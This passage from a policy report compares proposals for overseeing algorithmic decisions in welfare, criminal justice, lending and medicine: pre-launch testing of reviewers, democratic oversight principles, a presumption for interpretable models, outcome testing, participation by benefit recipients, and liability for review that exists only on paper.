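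| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Under Green's scheme, a decision is a candidate for automation only if it needs little discretion. A welfare office could consider automating checks on whether someone's income is below a legal limit, but not decisions about how much help a disabled person should get at home.

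Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to oversee an algorithm must also show that they can. He proposes laboratory tests, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners. Seeded errors would suit such tests. The agency would then publish its case, wait for approval, and monitor overrides after launch. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on the uses and impacts of a surveillance technology. The City Council must discuss the report in public and approve it before departments may use the technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as they already do for new regulations.

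Green judges reviewers more harshly than some of the evidence warrants. The hotline staff in Allegheny County did notice faulty scores, and many experiments gave participants no outside facts they could use to catch an error. But his remedy doesn't depend on that judgment, because an agency's tests will show if its reviewers are good. A more serious problem is delay, since officials who may be less accurate than the algorithm keep deciding cases while a council deliberates. Green replies that agencies can improve human decisions in other ways in the meantime. That is true, but it doesn't help people whom a better tool would have treated correctly.

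Legislators have adopted only parts of this approach. Many US jurisdictions have banned or suspended police use of facial recognition or predictive policing. At the time of Green's survey, several policies required assessments of an algorithm's accuracy or fairness, but none required public approval or a test of people and the algorithm together before launch. Among newer rules, the FDA's occasional usability tests come closest to such a test.

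### Oversight designed around distrust

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute shares many of Green's doubts about reviewers but would keep them and design the system to allow for their failings. He draws on democratic theory to derive six principles for overseeing AI, mainly in the public sector. Democracies use elections, courts and separated powers to guard against officials who may be incompetent or self-interested, and citizens can trust a government more because of these checks.

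| Principle | What it would mean for oversight | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Tests show that overseers are competent | People may disagree about what a good result is |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on one client | A new auditor has less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide, so that one person's bias or bad motives matter less | Groups can amplify errors |
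| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies with similar expertise check one another | Limiting a body's powers may shift decisions to a less expert one |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal or sue when oversight fails | They need to know how it failed |
| Transparency | The public learns who reviews, with what tools and how well | Lay readers must be able to use the information |

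The first principle is essentially Green's demand for evidence. The others address problems that his laboratory tests would miss. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract may pass any test of skill and still overlook a client's faults. Laux also worries that a written justification can create false certainty. An agency can count injuries, but it has to rely on contested judgments about fairness to decide whether its reviewers protect fundamental rights well enough. Laux proposes nothing like Green's public vote, so a community that objects to a system altogether would have less power to stop it.

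The AI Act applies a small part of the third principle by normally requiring two people to confirm a biometric match. Laux notes that if the aim is better judgment, the law should add a third person, because two are too few for their errors to cancel out. The Act mainly requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this focus on providers neglects design and working context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. Laux would like the technical standards under the Act to require organisations to disclose how well their overseers perform. The European standards bodies could still add this requirement, since they have not yet published a standard on oversight.

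### A legal presumption for readable models

Another approach is to stop using models that need a separate explanation. *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) proposes a legal presumption that any AI model the government uses in a US criminal case must be interpretable. The government would need strong evidence to justify using any other kind. Garrett and Rudin base this on a defendant's constitutional rights to due process and to confront the evidence, because a lawyer cannot cross-examine an expert about a calculation nobody can follow.

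A checklist from New Mexico, for example, scores the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime from 0 to 13. Being 22 or younger adds 2 points, a charge pending at the time of the offence adds 3, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction adds 1. A 21-year-old with both a pending charge and a conviction scores 6. If the pending charge belongs to someone else, the defence lawyer can see at once that the score should be 3. She could also argue that the checklist is wrong, for instance because it ignores the current charge.

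Opponents say that such models cost accuracy. The evidence differs by field.

- In credit, Rudin told the US Senate about a 2018 competition on loan data from the scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, because they did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible. Newer methods have since produced accurate ones from the same data.
- In criminal justice, where Rudin's short rule list roughly matched COMPAS, Garrett and Rudin argue that black boxes can even do worse, because criminal records contain many errors that only a readable model lets people notice.
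- In medicine, Rudin describes an interpretable model for critical care that neurologists can use and troubleshoot, and says that no black box built from the same patient data could beat it. But Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, maintain that in some medical uses an interpretable model will be less accurate. They reject post hoc explanations as a legal requirement too, and would rather have lawmakers face the trade-off openly.

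Rudin develops interpretable models herself, so a regulator should want to see the comparison repeated for each use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also advises testing the claim that little accuracy is lost. A presumption would turn this testing into a procedure. Suppose a bank tests two credit models on the same 10,000 past loans, and the complex one is wrong 500 times and the readable one 520 times. Twenty fewer errors are a weak reason to give up readability. If a hospital's complex model misreads 300 scans in 10,000 and the best readable one misreads 800, the hospital has a strong case for using the complex model. Lawmakers would still have to decide how large a difference in accuracy is enough to justify that choice.

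This procedure also answers the objection in the Center for Data Innovation's *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* (2022) that requiring interpretability would ban black boxes even where performance matters more, because a hospital can rebut the presumption. For language models, though, the presumption could come close to a ban. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a central and largely unsolved problem for regulators, which is how to verify from a model's inner workings that it contains no dangerous mechanisms, even when its weights are public.

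Companies may also resist using readable models because a rival could copy one from its explanations. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes models that explain each decision faithfully without letting an outsider reconstruct the model from a few queries. Those explanations would be enough for a refused applicant, but an auditor would still need to see the full model.

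Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity, and some of Garrett and Rudin's best examples concern secrecy. New York City had refused to disclose its DNA software, and stopped using it after a federal judge ordered the release of the code and experts found serious flaws. A duty to disclose could have exposed those flaws without any rule on model type. Some courts have ordered such disclosure, while others have protected developers' secrets. None of the laws examined in this report requires interpretable models for lending, hiring or medicine. The nearest proposal for finance comes from the Financial Stability Institute paper, which says supervisors could require them for critical decisions.

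### Judging systems by their results

An organisation can count a system's mistakes without explaining any of them. A law based on outcome testing would require the organisation to measure error rates before release, overall and for each affected group, and to keep measuring them afterwards. If the rates were too high, the organisation would have to repair or withdraw the system. Explanations would become secondary evidence that helps investigators find the cause of the errors.

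Testing many decisions together can reveal patterns that a reviewer of single cases would miss. Suppose a system makes decisions about 10,000 people, and its error rate is 4% for 9,000 of them and 14% for the other 1,000, who share a disability. An officer who reviews 20 cases a day will see about two from the smaller group each day, and a wrong decision in that group about every four days. Even if she recognises each error, she may never notice the pattern. An auditor who checks 500 decisions from each group can expect to find about 20 errors in the larger group and 70 in the smaller one, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

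The method is weaker for small groups. With 50 decisions from each group, the auditor would expect two errors in one and seven in the other, a difference that chance alone could produce. The method also needs a trustworthy record of what the right decision was. Allegheny County's score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which depends on how the authorities act as well as on whether the child is in danger. A test against that outcome could count the score as accurate when it repeats the authorities' mistakes. Banks have no record of what the right decision was for the applicants they refuse.

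A system can even pass an outcome test because of a dangerous error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an interpretable model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, built by Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which asthma lowered the predicted risk. The data did show this pattern, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients aggressively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment would have withheld it from asthmatic patients who depended on it. A test on the same records would have counted the model's predictions for these patients as accurate. The researchers found the problem because they could read the model, which is a good reason to keep explanations as secondary evidence.

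Regulators have adopted outcome testing more widely than the other proposals. US bank guidance, Canada's directive and California's health insurance law all call for some checking of results, but none sets an error rate at which an organisation must stop using the system.

If a bank shows that only 2% of its refusals are wrong, a refused applicant still doesn't know whether hers is one of them, or what she could tell the bank to find out. The CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet judgment and Regulation B both entitle people to reasons however accurate the system is. Lawmakers could use error rates to decide whether a bank may run the system and still require reasons for each refusal.

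### A role for the people affected

In their 2025 report for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would have people who receive public benefits help oversee the systems that make decisions about them. Recipients could join an oversight body with formal powers, ideally to approve or reject a use of AI, and at a minimum to demand information from the agency and its contractors, who otherwise rarely have to answer questions. Agencies would consult recipients from the first discussion of the problem until the system is retired, pay them for their time, and not count the payment against their benefits.

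Recipients know things that staff don't, so if software links a person to someone else's record in another database, that person is the most likely to notice. But a complaint usually corrects only the record it concerns, so the report combines recipients' participation with monitoring of the whole system. If an algorithm regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should correct the algorithm instead of leaving caseworkers to adjust each case. They should also investigate if caseworkers suddenly overrule it less often. Agencies would regularly publish results and reconsider whether the system is still worth its risks.

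This approach puts the burden on agencies, and the report recommends that they include the cost of oversight when deciding whether to buy a system. The evidence for the approach is thin. The report acknowledges that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice, and it draws on a workshop with recipients, officials and experts, and on its authors' experience of challenging such systems. Consultation can also be a formality. In the United States, agencies generally consult the public formally only where they must make a regulation, and by then they have usually settled their plans. The demand for real powers is meant to address this, but most agencies have yet to grant them.

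### Penalties for review that exists only on paper

A regulator can check that a company has appointed and trained a reviewer, but it is much harder to check whether the reviewer would overturn a wrong output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* suggests that a firm selling AI-assisted expert work could demonstrate this by promising its client a fixed sum if the work fails. A firm whose experts catch errors will seldom have to pay, so it can afford to promise more than a firm whose reviewers sign without checking.

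The sum has to exceed the client's loss, because clients cannot always establish that the work failed. If a job is worth v and the probability of establishing a failure is θ, the promised sum L covers the client on average only if

L ≥ v ÷ θ

For a job worth €100,000, the firm must promise €200,000 if the probability of establishing a failure is 0.5. Failures become harder to establish when the AI that checks the work relies on the same underlying model as the AI that produced it, because the two may share mistakes. If the probability falls to 0.4, the promise must rise to €250,000.

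Courts may not enforce such a promise. Contract law often limits agreed damages to near the actual loss. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English law has allowed more if the sum is proportionate to a legitimate interest. The paper argues that keeping capable human reviewers could be such an interest, but its author knows of no court that has accepted this. The author runs a compliance firm and set the model's values from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from market data. The clause would also do little for the woman the bank refused, because she has no contract that could include it.

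Legislation could protect her, but the EU has moved slowly. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and has not replaced it. Wilson and colleagues point out that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what that person did. The researchers call such claims "humanwashing". EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which lets courts presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This could help an injured patient, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan.

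Some rules already penalise nominal review indirectly. Under the GDPR, it counts as no review, as an Amsterdam court found in a case involving Uber. Colorado's draft presumption would require companies to show that their decision-makers did more than follow the system.

Tougher penalties might only produce better paperwork. They would work best if the company had to show results, such as its reviewers' scores on seeded errors, instead of signatures. Making officers personally liable would put even more of the blame on the person with the least control over the system. Green would judge operators by whether anyone could reasonably have done what the agency asked of them, and would hold the agency's leaders responsible for choosing the system.

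### Why keep individual review?

None of these proposals gives an applicant someone to talk to. According to the strong dignity argument, this is reason enough to keep a human decision-maker. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. But an official who spends two seconds on a case hardly shows more respect, so the argument is more convincing if the official listens to the applicant.

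An algorithm applies rules fixed in advance, and some people's circumstances don't fit them. This is a reason for human review regardless of how people feel about machines. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban doubt that software can judge whether someone "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive an agency, and note that the data behind such systems often represent disabled people poorly. If only one applicant in 10,000 has a certain combination of problems, outcome testing will never measure the error rate for people like her, so someone has to look at her case.

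Agencies adopt algorithms partly to treat similar people alike, but reviewers' discretion can bring unequal treatment back, as the overrides by US judges show. The risk is lower when a reviewer changes an outcome because of a new fact, such as a recent job loss, than when the reviewer weighs the same facts differently.

The right to be heard protects people who have such facts to offer. *AI's Growing Due Process Problem*, a 2025 position paper, describes due process as a right to a fair chance to argue against an unfair decision. When a US agency denies someone benefits, that person is generally entitled to notice, reasons and a hearing before a human officer. Laws in Europe, the UK and Colorado also provide for some form of human review on request.

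These rights often fail in practice. Green objects that review on request leaves the work to people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, or have no other standard to apply because it has replaced the old criteria. To make the right easier to use, they suggest, for example, that an agency consider presuming that applicants qualify if it falls behind with its oversight and decisions are delayed.
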